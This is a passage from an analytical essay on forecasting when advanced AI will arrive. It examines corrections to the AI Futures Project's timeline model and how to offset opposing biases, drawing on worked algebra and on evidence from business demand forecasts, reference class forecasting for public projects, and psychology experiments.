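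Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that many curves fit the data, but defended the adjustments. They said the curve titotal preferred levelled off at a score of 0.5, even though the reference solutions already scored 1.0. They also argued that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to act on some AI timeline, and a person who refuses to state one will usually act as if AI were far away.

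Another reader complained more harshly that, with so many inputs to choose, the forecasters could have tuned the model until it agreed with what they already believed, and might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but probably had done so to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. If so, a forecaster's bias can enter twice, through the inputs and through the final adjustment.

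titotal also found a real mistake. The old model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. It started at 1.1 and rose to 8.5 by the time AI could do all of a company's coding. Halfway there, the program used the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1

Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9

The program had therefore assumed far too much help from AI in the intervening years. Correcting this one error moved the median about nine months later. With corrections from a second critic and a few of the group's own, the median in one version of the model shifted from August 2027 to November 2029. The group paid each critic $500.

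In April 2025, the two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that could do all of a company's coding. Lifland had chosen 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong. The corrected version gave a date very close to his, so his allowance for undiscovered mistakes was a good guess at a better model's result.

The 18 months he added that December have fared worse so far. By August 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. That was two and a half years earlier than his adjusted date and slightly earlier than the model's unadjusted one. The milestone hasn't arrived, so neither date has been proved wrong. Business forecasters also adjust models by hand, with mixed results.

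### Adjusting the inputs

Forecasters can also correct for bias before they run a model. In August 2026 Kokotajlo used a simple method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4 times, which is probably an overestimate. Kokotajlo chose 2, based partly on a colleague's private estimate.

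He then assumed that the speed-up, minus 1, doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20. The wait in months is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

which leads to May 2028. Applying the same formula to other inputs shows how much depends on his corrections.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | May 2029 |
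| 2 (Kokotajlo's choice) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic employees' estimate) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo's correction also offsets one error against another, but it's easier to defend than comparing two lists of biases. He had one measurement that was probably too low and another that was probably too high, with a known reason for each error, so the truth likely lay between them. The two measurements also limit how far the correction can go, which lists of biases don't.

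The last row of the table uses the doubling time that Kokotajlo got from Anthropic's surveys, after correcting for one unusually strong model. He used five months instead because he was partly deferring to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the true figure was longer. This moved his forecast about six months later.

### The date in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future year by year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting it in January 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and his coauthor Lifland's was 2031. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the team left the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile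 fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

Many readers took 2027 as the prediction of Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In November 2025 the group added a note to the front page of AI 2027 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

A scenario built by choosing the most likely next development at each point tends to run ahead of events, even when its writers judge each step well. They leave out wars, pandemics and chip factory fires because each is unlikely in any given year. But suppose there are ten such possible delays, each independent of the others and with a 7% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, so a median forecast has to allow for them.

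One commentator predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast for this reason, and wished the writers had warned of it more visibly. Lifland thought perhaps they should have, but he also feared that more caveats would have made them less credible to readers unused to forecasts.

A reader can turn the scenario into something closer to a forecast by stretching it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. At that pace, something the story places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 36 to 46 months and happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Kokotajlo's median at publication falls in or just before that period. (In November Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, and now expect some of the story's main events in 2027 after all.)

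The group's August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so they also leave out any deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. Anyone who expects one would need to add time to these dates. Comparing the dates with a forecast that already allows for a slowdown would exaggerate the disagreement.

### Todd's rules of thumb

Another way to correct for possible bias is to forecast halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, as Benjamin Todd does. This guards against both overreacting to a short burst of progress and ignoring it.

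The midpoint between a slow trend and a fast one depends on the units being averaged. Suppose a time horizon of one hour doubles every seven months on the slow trend and every four months on the fast one. After two years, it is about 11 hours on the slow trend and 64 on the fast one. The midpoint is 37 hours if forecasters average the hours, but 26 if they average the number of doublings. If they instead estimate when the horizon will reach 64 hours, they get 24 months on the fast trend and 42 on the slow one, with a midpoint of 33 months. None of these midpoints is wrong, but a forecaster who switches between methods can make a date earlier or later without noticing.

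A midpoint between the two trends also can't be faster than the fast trend, and Todd says he put too little weight on progress speeding up even more. He stopped making these errors by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If the two trends are equally likely, a range that includes both is a better forecast than the midpoint, because the midpoint may be an outcome that neither trend leads to.

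His other rule is for the leaders of AI companies. When they say something will happen within six months, he reads that as six to 18 months. He based this rule on the same 18 months of results he was judging, so it describes the leaders' past errors and hasn't yet been tested on new predictions.

It's also unclear how to apply the rule to longer waits. Todd's evidence fits both adding up to a year to the stated wait and multiplying it by up to three, because both can turn six months into 18. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving dates like 2027 and 2028 for AGI. If a leader said then that AGI was two years away, adding a year would mean it arrives by the end of 2028 at the latest, while tripling the wait would mean the end of 2031 at the latest.

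### Cotra's forecast and the pull of respectability

Cotra's 2020 forecast is the best-known case of a forecaster later correcting her own date. Using a method she called biological anchors, she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She then projected how much computing power developers would be able to use, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. She forecast that AI would arrive when the available computing power reached the amount needed, which gave a median of 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, and early in 2026 she found that she had underestimated AI again, this time on time horizons.

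Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had rejected the method from the start. He thought its premises were false and nobody knew the date, but if he had to name the direction of the error, he would say the forecast was too late. He has since put most of the blame on Cotra's employer at the time, the funder Open Philanthropy, which he believes selected and rewarded people for holding certain opinions. If he is right, the forecast was late partly because a later date was more respectable and so more likely to get a hearing.

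One reader of Astral Codex Ten used to think that forecasts leaned early because people want to live to see AGI, but now thinks the biases pushed toward later dates, even if Cotra wasn't aware of those biases. But the same reader warned against adjusting for people's supposed motives instead of looking at what they say and how well they have predicted. Such adjustments are easy to justify, and in this reader's experience they are "actively misleading".

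Ordinary errors in the inputs are a simpler explanation for at least part of the error than pressure to look respectable. Tom Davidson later built a model that used Cotra's method to set the computing power AGI would need, and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. It originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he and Cotra had expected, and with updated figures the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Input errors alone can therefore move such a forecast by about a decade. Pressure might have influenced the choice of inputs, but neither Yudkowsky nor the reader offers evidence that it did.

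The AI Futures Project also thinks better of the method than Yudkowsky does. In its view, earlier forecasters who compared computers with the brain have done surprisingly well. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and neither has changed his date much since.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who used a similar method, did change his forecast. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. If it arrives in 2030, his first date will have been 20 years too early and his revised date 10 years too late. Forecasters can overcorrect after an error, so they should be careful about how far they move their dates.

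### Correcting a date twice

Adjusting someone else's forecast can count the same delay twice if the forecaster has already allowed for it. The participant who added five years to Cotra's dates for slow adoption and regulation mentioned that her dates already included some allowance for such effects, so part of the five years may have been double-counted.

Sempere's advice can cause the same problem. He had a weak impression that the people most convinced that advanced AI would arrive early took their models' outputs at face value, and for them it makes sense to add some doubt. But in his December 2025 forecast, Lifland had already moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for faults in the model. A reader who added another 18 months to the second date for the same reason would arrive at the end of 2033.

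Double counting is harder to spot when forecasters adjust an input to their forecast. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months already reflected Lifland's opinion, so averaging the two men's dates gives that opinion extra weight. The average would also look like agreement between two separate judgements.

To avoid this, a reader can start from the unadjusted figure, list the adjustments the forecaster already made, and make only those that are missing. This works for the AI Futures Project because it publishes the model's output, the final forecast and the reasons they differ. It doesn't work for most survey answers and prediction sites, which give only a final number. Some of the people behind that number may have already added years to correct for their enthusiasm or subtracted years to correct for their caution.

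## The arithmetic of offsetting opposing biases

Mira, the invented forecaster, guessed how many years to add to her median for one bias and subtract for another. Some algebra shows how wrong her guesses can be before the correction makes her forecast worse.

### Biases as multipliers

Adding and subtracting years works badly when the wait is short. If Mira took three years off the date of a milestone she expects in two years, the new date would be in the past. Multiplying the wait avoids this. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, guidance for British officials who plan public projects, adds 39% to the building time of an unusual building such as a specialist hospital, so 28 months becomes about 39 months. For new equipment and software, the starting figure is 54%.

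Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes several biases easier to combine. The natural logarithm (ln) of 1.5 is about 0.41, so multiplying a wait by 1.5 adds 0.41 to its logarithm, and dividing by 1.5 subtracts 0.41. The size of a bias is then

b = ln(forecast wait ÷ the wait the forecaster would give without the bias)

If the planning fallacy shrinks a nine-year wait to six, then b = ln(6 ÷ 9) ≈ −0.41. The value of b is negative when the forecast date is too early and positive when it is too late. The method covers only the scenarios in a forecast where the milestone arrives, because a wait that never ends has no finite logarithm.

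### When a correction helps

1. A forecast's error, in logarithms, is b + e. Here e is noise that averages zero and has standard deviation σ.
2. The forecaster subtracts a correction c from the logarithm of the wait, which leaves an error of b − c + e.
3. The mean squared error is b² + σ² before the correction and (b − c)² + σ² after it.
4. The change is (b − c)² − b², which equals c × (c − 2b).
5. This is negative only if c lies between 0 and 2b.

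So a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the bias and is less than twice as large. The table applies this rule to the nine-year wait that the planning fallacy has shortened to six years.

| Correction to the six-year forecast | Corrected wait | Squared log error from bias |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.2 (wrong direction) | 5 years | 0.35 |
| None | 6 years | 0.16 |
| Multiply by 1.25 | 7.5 years | 0.03 |
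| Multiply by 1.5 | 9 years | 0 |
| Multiply by 2 | 12 years | 0.08 |
| Multiply by 2.25 | 13.5 years | 0.16 |
| Multiply by 3 | 18 years | 0.48 |

Any multiplier between 1 and 2.25 improves this forecast, so a correction in the right direction can be far from the ideal size and still help. Any multiplier below 1 makes the forecast worse.

Step 3 assumes that the correction is unrelated to the noise. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), a statistics paper, gives two similar conditions for a different kind of estimate: the correction should predict the error better than a guess of zero would, and should not be too closely correlated with the errors that remain. A forecaster could easily break the second condition. In a pessimistic week they might give an unusually late date and also decide the planning fallacy is severe, so they would add the most years to dates that were already too late.

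The result also depends on measuring errors in logarithms. Shifting every logarithm by the same amount leaves the scatter unchanged, but multiplying every wait by 1.5 makes the scatter in years 1.5 times as large. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2016) gives an example in which the added scatter outweighs the benefit of removing the bias. The simplest estimate of a population's variance from a sample of N values is too low on average, and multiplying it by N ÷ (N − 1) removes the bias exactly. Yet the corrected estimate has a larger mean squared error for some kinds of data. For values spread evenly over a range, the error is 26% larger with samples of five.

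### When the size of the bias is uncertain

Forecasters never know b. Suppose that, given everything the forecaster knows, b has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. The expected squared error after a correction c is

(m − c)² + s² + σ²

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when c = m. The best correction is therefore the mean, which reduces the expected squared error by m². The s² term remains for any c, so the forecaster should widen the forecast's log spread from σ to √(σ² + s²).

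Measurement scientists have the same rule, that a correction can widen an estimate's range even when it doesn't change the estimate. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), their international guide, gives the example of a voltage measurement with an uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The correction is zero but has an uncertainty of 8.7 microvolts, so the combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts.

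Forecasters can easily mistake a rough estimate of a bias for m. Suppose a forecaster whose true bias is −0.41 estimates it by averaging the log errors of past forecasts, which have a standard deviation of 0.6. With two independent forecasts, the average has a standard deviation of 0.6 ÷ √2, or 0.42. Without a correction, the bias adds 0.16 to the expected squared error. Subtracting the two-forecast average in full would raise that to 0.18, while subtracting the average of ten independent forecasts would lower it to 0.04.

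*MC$^2$* (2026), a paper on solving equations by simulation, gives the general condition that a correction lowers mean squared error exactly when it reduces squared bias by more than it increases variance. In *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025), one established method failed this condition in small samples, adding so much variance that the uncorrected estimate did better. The remedy is to apply only part of a noisy correction, and a smaller part the noisier it is. A properly chosen m already includes this reduction.

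### An invented example

Noor, another invented forecaster, has the same median wait as Mira, six years, but a narrower range. The logarithm of her wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives an 80% interval of 2.8 to 12.9 years (6 divided by and multiplied by e^(1.28 × 0.6), where e is about 2.718).

Noor thinks the planning fallacy has made her wait too short by a factor of 1.5, and exponential growth bias has made it too long by a factor of 1.6. Laboratory experiments found both biases, but these sizes are made up. Her log uncertainties are 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the planning factor is between 1.1 and 2.0, and the same chance that the growth factor is between 1.1 and 2.4. If the two uncertainties are independent, she can correct her forecast as follows:

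1. The new median is 6 × 1.5 ÷ 1.6, or about 5.6 years.
2. The new log spread is √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.4²), or about 0.78.
3. The new 80% interval runs from 5.6 ÷ 2.72 to 5.6 × 2.72, or about 2.1 to 15.3 years.

The two biases nearly cancel in the median, but correcting for both widens the forecast because the size of each bias is uncertain. Dividing by an uncertain number adds uncertainty just as multiplying by one does. Noor's median moves by less than five months, but the probability she gives to advanced AI arriving within two years rises from 3% to 9%, and the probability she gives to it taking more than 15 years rises from 6% to 10%. If she moved the median without widening the range, her 80% interval would contain the outcome only about 68% of the time.

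Noor gains little by shifting her median. Her net correction is 0.06 in logarithms, and it reduces her expected squared error by less than 1%. Because she is so unsure of both factors, there is only a 53% chance that the correction improves her median. JCGM lets scientists ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with the overall uncertainty, and Noor's correction is about a twelfth of her overall uncertainty. But she can't ignore her uncertainty about the two biases, which accounts for about 40% of her final variance.

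Noor may have chosen a spread of 0.6 partly because she doubted her own judgement, in which case adding the full 0.3 and 0.4 would count some of that doubt twice. An offset forecast should usually be wider than one that ignores the biases, but not necessarily wider than one whose author has already thought about them.

Medical statisticians have done this calculation with real data. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, combined eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies against their baby's blood. The paper's four authors judged the likely size of each bias in each study. They gave 67% ranges because people judge ranges at moderate confidence levels better than ranges at very high ones.

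| Biases allowed for | Odds of developing antibodies, treated ÷ untreated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Those that don't depend on how well the injection works | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 |

The two sets of corrections moved the estimate in opposite directions, and each widened the interval. Overall, the estimate shifted by about 10%, while its variance almost tripled. The assessors could read the studies' methods, so they had much more information than someone guessing the biases in an AI timeline.

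### Correcting only one bias

Suppose Noor's factors are exactly right, so that an unbiased forecaster would have said 5.6 years. If she knows only about the planning fallacy, she will multiply her forecast of six years by 1.5 and get nine. If she knows only about growth bias, she will divide it by 1.6 and get 3.75. Both results are much further from 5.6 years than her original forecast was.

| Correction | Median | 80% interval |
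|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 years | 2.8 to 12.9 |
| Both biases | 5.6 years | 2.1 to 15.3 |
| Planning fallacy only | 9.0 years | 3.8 to 21.3 |
| Growth bias only | 3.75 years | 1.5 to 9.4 |
| Both, with the planning fallacy corrected twice | 8.4 years | 2.9 to 24.7 |
| Both, with growth bias corrected twice | 3.5 years | 1.1 to 10.8 |

Removing only one of two opposing biases makes a forecast more accurate only if that bias is more than twice as large as the other on a logarithmic scale. If the biases are expressed as multipliers, the one removed must be larger than the square of the other. Correcting only for the planning fallacy would have helped Noor if its factor had been above 1.6², or 2.56.

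Economists know this problem as the theory of the second best. *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases* (Besharov, 2004) applies it to psychology, using the example of a friend who is overconfident about exams and business ventures. Teaching the friend to be less optimistic might not help if the optimism was offsetting another bias. Even correcting every known bias could help or hurt if others remain unknown. *The Epistemology of Second Best* (Lawson, 2022) extends the argument to every process of acquiring knowledge.

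Correcting for one known bias still reduces error on average if the unknown biases are as likely to push one way as the other, though it may hurt in a particular case. Suppose Noor knows about one bias, b, and the biases she doesn't know about have a combined effect u. Her expected squared error is b² plus the variance of u if she does nothing, and only the variance of u if she corrects for b. Correcting for only one bias is a mistake when the forecaster has some reason to expect that the missing biases push the other way, as anyone correcting an AI timeline for the planning fallacy does.

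### Correcting twice

Correcting for the same bias twice makes c equal to 2b, the point where a correction stops helping. The six-year forecast in the first table should have been nine years, but multiplying it by 1.5 twice gives 13.5. The error is the same size as the original in logarithms but larger in years, since the forecast is now 4.5 years too late instead of three years too early.

British officials have a procedure for avoiding this. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells them to base an optimism correction on their organisation's past forecast errors and to shrink it as they deal with particular risks. In a worked example from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, planners add £66 million to a £100 million project. They then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million, so they cut the correction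 from £66 million to £36 million.

Forecasters can do the same with multipliers. If Noor got her six years from someone who had already multiplied by 1.2 for the planning fallacy, and she thinks the full factor is 1.5, she should multiply by 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

A correction also has to be applied to the same kind of estimate it was measured on. Until 2021, British transport planners added their percentage correction for optimism to a cost that already included an allowance for identified risks. According to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change note to active mode appraisal toolkit*, they now add it to the basic cost. For a scheme with a basic cost of £100 million, £20 million of identified risks and a 50% correction, the old method gives £180 million and the new one £150 million. Either could be right, depending on whether the 50% came from comparing final costs with basic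 costs or with risk-adjusted ones. Similarly, a correction measured on people's first guesses would be too large for a forecast that its author has already adjusted.

### Biases that vary together

Noor assumed that the size of one bias tells her nothing about the size of the other. But someone who forecasts by gut feeling may have both biases strongly, and someone who works carefully from data may have little of either. In that case the two sizes are positively correlated. If the planning factor turns out larger than she thought, the growth factor probably will too, and the two surprises partly cancel. With a correlation of r, the variance of the net bias is

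0.3² + 0.4² − 2 × r × 0.3 × 0.4

A correlation of 0.5 shrinks her final interval from 2.1–15.3 years to 2.3–13.8 years. The correlation could also be negative, because engineers at AI companies may be very optimistic about their own projects but have little growth bias left after seeing so many growth charts. A correlation of −0.5 widens the interval to 1.9–16.8 years. The median stays at 5.6 years in every case.

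When biases push the same way, correlation has the opposite effect, and a forecaster who overlooks a positive correlation will give too narrow a range. Turner and colleagues left correlations out because they are hard to judge, and thought their intervals were probably still too narrow as a result.

### Why counting biases doesn't work

Collins's *Opposing biases* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock as writing that "good judgment requires balancing opposing biases". Counting the biases in each direction doesn't achieve this, because the net bias depends on their sizes. Suppose a forecaster names three biases that each make the forecast wait too short by a factor of 1.1, and one that makes it too long by a factor of 1.6. Going by the count, three to one, the forecaster would move the date later. But the three biases together shorten the wait by a factor of only 1.1³, or about 1.33, so the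 forecast wait is still about 20% too long and the date should move earlier.

The count also depends on how finely a forecaster divides the list. They could list the planning fallacy once, or list the neglect of chip delays, software delays and staff shortages as three separate biases. Turner and colleagues listed the dose of the injection and its timing as two biases, but later thought they should have treated them as one. They also reject quality scores, which add up a study's faults, partly because these scores ignore the direction of each bias.

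Most checklists for judging scientific studies rate the risk of bias but not its likely direction or size, according to *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias for studies included*, guidance for reviews of environmental research. The guidance tells reviewers who can't estimate the direction or size not to make an uninformed guess.

A forecaster in that position can set m to zero and still allow for s. If Noor had no idea of the direction of her net bias, but thought its standard deviation was 0.5, she would keep her median of six years and widen her interval to 2.2–16.3 years. This is almost the forecast she got by estimating both biases and offsetting them.

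## Experiments on correcting biased estimates

Noor could calculate her best correction because she had assigned a size to each bias. Most forecasters have to guess how much to correct, and psychologists have tested how well people do this. Other researchers have compared thousands of corrected business forecasts and public budgets with actual outcomes. None of these tests involved forecasts of when AI will arrive. The most successful corrections were usually based on good information about the case or a record of similar cases.

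### Correcting by intuition

*Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (Wilson and Brekke, 1994) lists four things people need to correct a bias in their own judgement. They must notice that something has influenced them, want to correct for it, know the direction and size of its effect, and be able to adjust their answer accordingly. Mira notices that she may underrate exponential growth, wants to correct for it and can easily change her date. But she doesn't know the size of the effect, so she can't tell whether a three-year correction is too much or too little.

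Wilson and Brekke report that making people aware of a bias was enough to remove it in some of the experiments they reviewed, but that people in others adjusted too little (quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010).

People can also adjust too much. Wegener and Petty (1995) proposed that people correct according to their own theory of how something has influenced them, whether or not the theory is true. Someone who thinks something raised their estimate will lower it, and if there was no such influence, the correction biases the estimate downward.

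*Flexible correction processes in social judgment* describes two experiments on persuasion that fit this account. In the first, a likable source persuaded people more than an unlikable one, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters asked people to remove any bias from their judgement. In the second, the source's likability didn't sway people who had thought carefully about the message. When asked to remove bias, they corrected for likability anyway, and so favoured the message from the unlikable source.

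The wording of a warning affects whether people correct their judgements. In three studies with 333 students, *The smell of bias* compared two warnings. Students who were told outright that the context had biased them corrected their judgements in every condition. Students who were told to correct only if they felt there might be a bias made corrections when the source of the bias was obvious, but not when it was subtle.

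A forecaster who reads that people in AI tend to predict early dates may add years to her forecast even if it doesn't have that bias. If she relies on her own sense of where she is biased, she will probably correct for the influence of a scenario she read yesterday but overlook the more gradual influence of her colleagues.

### Changing a model's forecast by hand

Companies often adjust the output of a forecasting model, much as the AI Futures Project does, but they find out within weeks whether the adjustment helped. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) examines 66,068 sales forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software forecast each product's sales for the next month, or for the next week at the retailer. Staff from departments such as sales and marketing then met and decided whether to change the figure, for example because of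 a planned promotion. They changed 19% of the forecasts, and the table gives the median percentage error for those.

| Change | Error of the software's forecast | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers lowered the forecast | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer raised the forecast | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer lowered the forecast | 25.0% | 20.9% |

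Lowering a forecast usually helped, but raising one was risky. Even at the manufacturers, a few very bad increases raised the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%, although the median error fell. About a third of the manufacturers' increases and half of the retailer's were in the wrong direction, because sales were below the software's original forecast.

The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), reports that changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, and smaller ones often reduced accuracy. In the earlier version, 74% of the manufacturers' larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of their smaller ones.

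This doesn't mean a forecaster should make bigger corrections. Fildes and colleagues think planners made large changes when they had reliable information and small ones when they were less sure. They also tested a ban on the smallest half of all changes, but it didn't clearly improve forecasts on new data.

They also tried cutting every change in half. This lowered the retailer's median error on increases from 41.8% to 31.1%, though ignoring the staff's changes would have lowered it to 26.1%. For the retailer's decreases, halving raised the error from 19.4% to 23.2%, because many of those changes were already too small. Halving is a good correction for overshooting, so forecasters need to know whether they overshoot before using it.

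The companies' staff had little chance to find this out, because their software didn't show past errors clearly. When manufacturers changed a forecast in the wrong direction, a third of their changes in the following period were wrong in direction too. Even good feedback may not be enough. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people kept making changes while a screen showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

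A planned promotion is a specific event that the software doesn't account for. The closest equivalent for an AI timeline is a specific fact missing from the model, such as a known delay in building data centres. The study supports adjusting for such facts more than for a general feeling that the model is too fast. The lesson for AI forecasters is limited, though, because a promotion's effect resembles that of earlier promotions, and nobody has yet seen the last few years before AGI.

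The result about direction is hard to apply to AI forecasts. Planners seemed to be too hopeful about sales, and those at the retailer also confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. In AI forecasts, the hopeful direction depends on the forecaster. The head of an AI company hopes for an earlier date, so their manual changes toward earlier dates deserve more suspicion, while someone who fears AI hopes for a later one.

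### Correcting from records

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate using records of similar finished projects, rather than intuition about the bias. The forecaster works out how far each project exceeded its estimate and uses the distribution of those overruns to adjust the new estimate. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, after a review of 50 projects found that they had cost an average of 38% more than planned.

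The British Treasury's percentage additions, called uplifts, come from that review. For a specialist hospital, the uplift raises an estimated building time of 28 months to about 39. Planners can reduce the uplift if they have dealt with the causes of past delays. In one Treasury example, they have fully dealt with four causes and partly dealt with a fifth.

| Cause of past delays | Share of the uplift | Part dealt with | Reduction |
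|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractors | 5% | All | 5% |
| Complex design | 2% | All | 2% |
| Inadequate business case | 22% | 40% | 8.8% |
| Poor information about the project | 5% | All | 5% |
| Features of the site | 3% | All | 3% |
| Total | | | 23.8% |

The remaining uplift is 39% × (1 − 0.238), or 29.7%, and the corrected building time is

28 × 1.297 ≈ 36.3 months

Five good reasons to expect this hospital project to go better than earlier ones therefore shorten the corrected time by less than three months. In practice, planners can find reasons to cut more than that. A post on LSE's blog about the high-speed railway HS2 warns that reducing the uplift because of plans to manage risks reintroduces optimism into the estimate. AI forecasters could make the same mistake by accepting a correction for the planning fallacy and then reducing it with a list of reasons why AI is different.

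Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, checked whether budgets improved. The 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019 exceeded their budgets by only 5% on average. Planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects stayed within it. (If each project had exactly a 50% chance, a result at least this good would occur about one time in ten.) In the United States, which didn't use the method, planners aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

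The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit. The earlier figure covers public projects of many kinds, while Park's later group contains only transport projects. Park also counted only cost increases that came after a project was fully designed, and much of the usual increase occurs earlier. The American comparison is better evidence because it covers the same years and similar projects. The UK government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports average cost increases of only 7% on rail projects once planners had included uplifts and other allowances.

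The costs of individual projects remained very hard to predict. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If the spread was equally wide before 2003, removing nearly all of the average bias cut the root mean square error only from 55 points to 40. An uplift raises every estimate by the same percentage, so it doesn't identify which projects will go over budget.

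Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly positive but mixed results. In a study of Turkish public buildings, the method gave the best cost estimates before the design stage, but other methods did better afterwards, when planners knew more about each building. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for the method, perhaps because the existing estimates had little error to correct. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a railway signalling project for which the method was inaccurate.

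Correction can also lead to worse decisions. A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some that lost money, but also some worth building, with no overall economic gain. Park mentions another concern, that planners might become more optimistic once they know someone will correct their estimates. Similarly, an AI company would have a reason to announce earlier dates if its readers routinely added two years to them.

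### Why AI has no agreed reference class

A reference class has to contain finished cases, and nobody has yet built AI that can do everything people do. Forecasters therefore have to use other kinds of cases, and which ones they choose can change the forecast date more than any other step. For example, Mira might correct her forecast of a six-year wait by multiplying it by the ratio of actual to predicted waits in some set of past forecasts.

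| Past forecasts | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Mira's corrected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students finishing a thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 9.8 years |
| British equipment and software projects | As planned | 54% longer | 9.2 years |
| AI researchers on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem | About 30 years | Under 2 years | Under 5 months |
| Herbert Simon in 1960, on machines doing any human work | 20 years | At least 66 years | At least 20 years |

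The first two rows contain many cases, but they are about people's own projects. The third is recent and about AI, but it covers a single problem in the field where AI has surprised people most. Simon's prediction is about nearly the right milestone, but it is also a single case, and people remember it because it failed.

Ordinary projects have this difficulty too, but less severely. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more properties made the method more accurate but left fewer past projects to compare with, which made the results less reliable. A road planner can compare a project with all past roads or only with those through mountains. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the narrowest class is empty, and the broader ones give conflicting corrections, some moving the forecast date earlier and others later.

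The reference class would also have to include technologies that people expected and still don't have, because the average wait will be too short if a forecaster records only inventions that arrived. Averaging several classes avoids relying on a single one, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice relies on the intuition that the method is supposed to replace.

Reference classes are more useful for milestones close to ones that AI has already passed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made many forecasts about benchmarks, and forecasters could use its record to correct its next forecast. But the correction would be least reliable just after a jump in progress, when earlier forecasters did much better than usual.

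### Arguing against one's own estimate

A forecaster without a track record can look for reasons why their first answer might be wrong. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this on people with strong views about the death penalty, who read studies of whether it deters murder. People in this situation usually find the study that supports their view more convincing and come away with stronger views. It helped to ask them, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's method the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't prevent the bias.

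Forecasters can ask the same question about evidence on AI without knowing how biased they are. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic relied partly on the company's own data. Forecasters who accept the estimate could ask whether they would have trusted the same data if it had shown no speed-up, and those who reject it could ask whether they would still have objected to the data.

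Considering the opposite also weakens anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), gave experts a number before asking for their own estimate. The number influenced them less when they first listed arguments against it. In a second experiment, anchoring and considering the opposite had additive effects, as if each pushed the estimate separately. If so, strong enough counterarguments could push an estimate past where it would have been without the anchor.

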